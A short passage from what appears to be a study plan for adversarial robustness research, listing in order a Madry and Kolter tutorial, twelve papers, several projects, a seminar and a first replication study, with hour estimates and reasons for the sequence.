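1. The tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, then project 2 (27 hours).
2. The twelve papers, in order (60 hours). Write half a page on each about what would have to be true for its main claim to be wrong.
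3. Project 3 (12 hours), which also sets up the code for the next step.
4. Project 4 in full (60 hours). It comes after the papers because a beginner whose attack fails can't otherwise tell a strong defence from a weak attack.
5. Eight weeks in a seminar or reading group (40 hours). Simon Fraser University's *CMPT479/982* (2026) is a good model, with four weeks of lectures followed by eight weeks in which students present papers for 20 minutes each. Explaining a paper to people who can ask questions quickly exposes what the speaker has not understood.
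6. A first study of one's own. A good one repeats an experiment from one of the twelve papers and changes a single thing, such as the data set or the attacker's number of attempts. If the original result doesn't come back before the change, that is the first thing to investigate.
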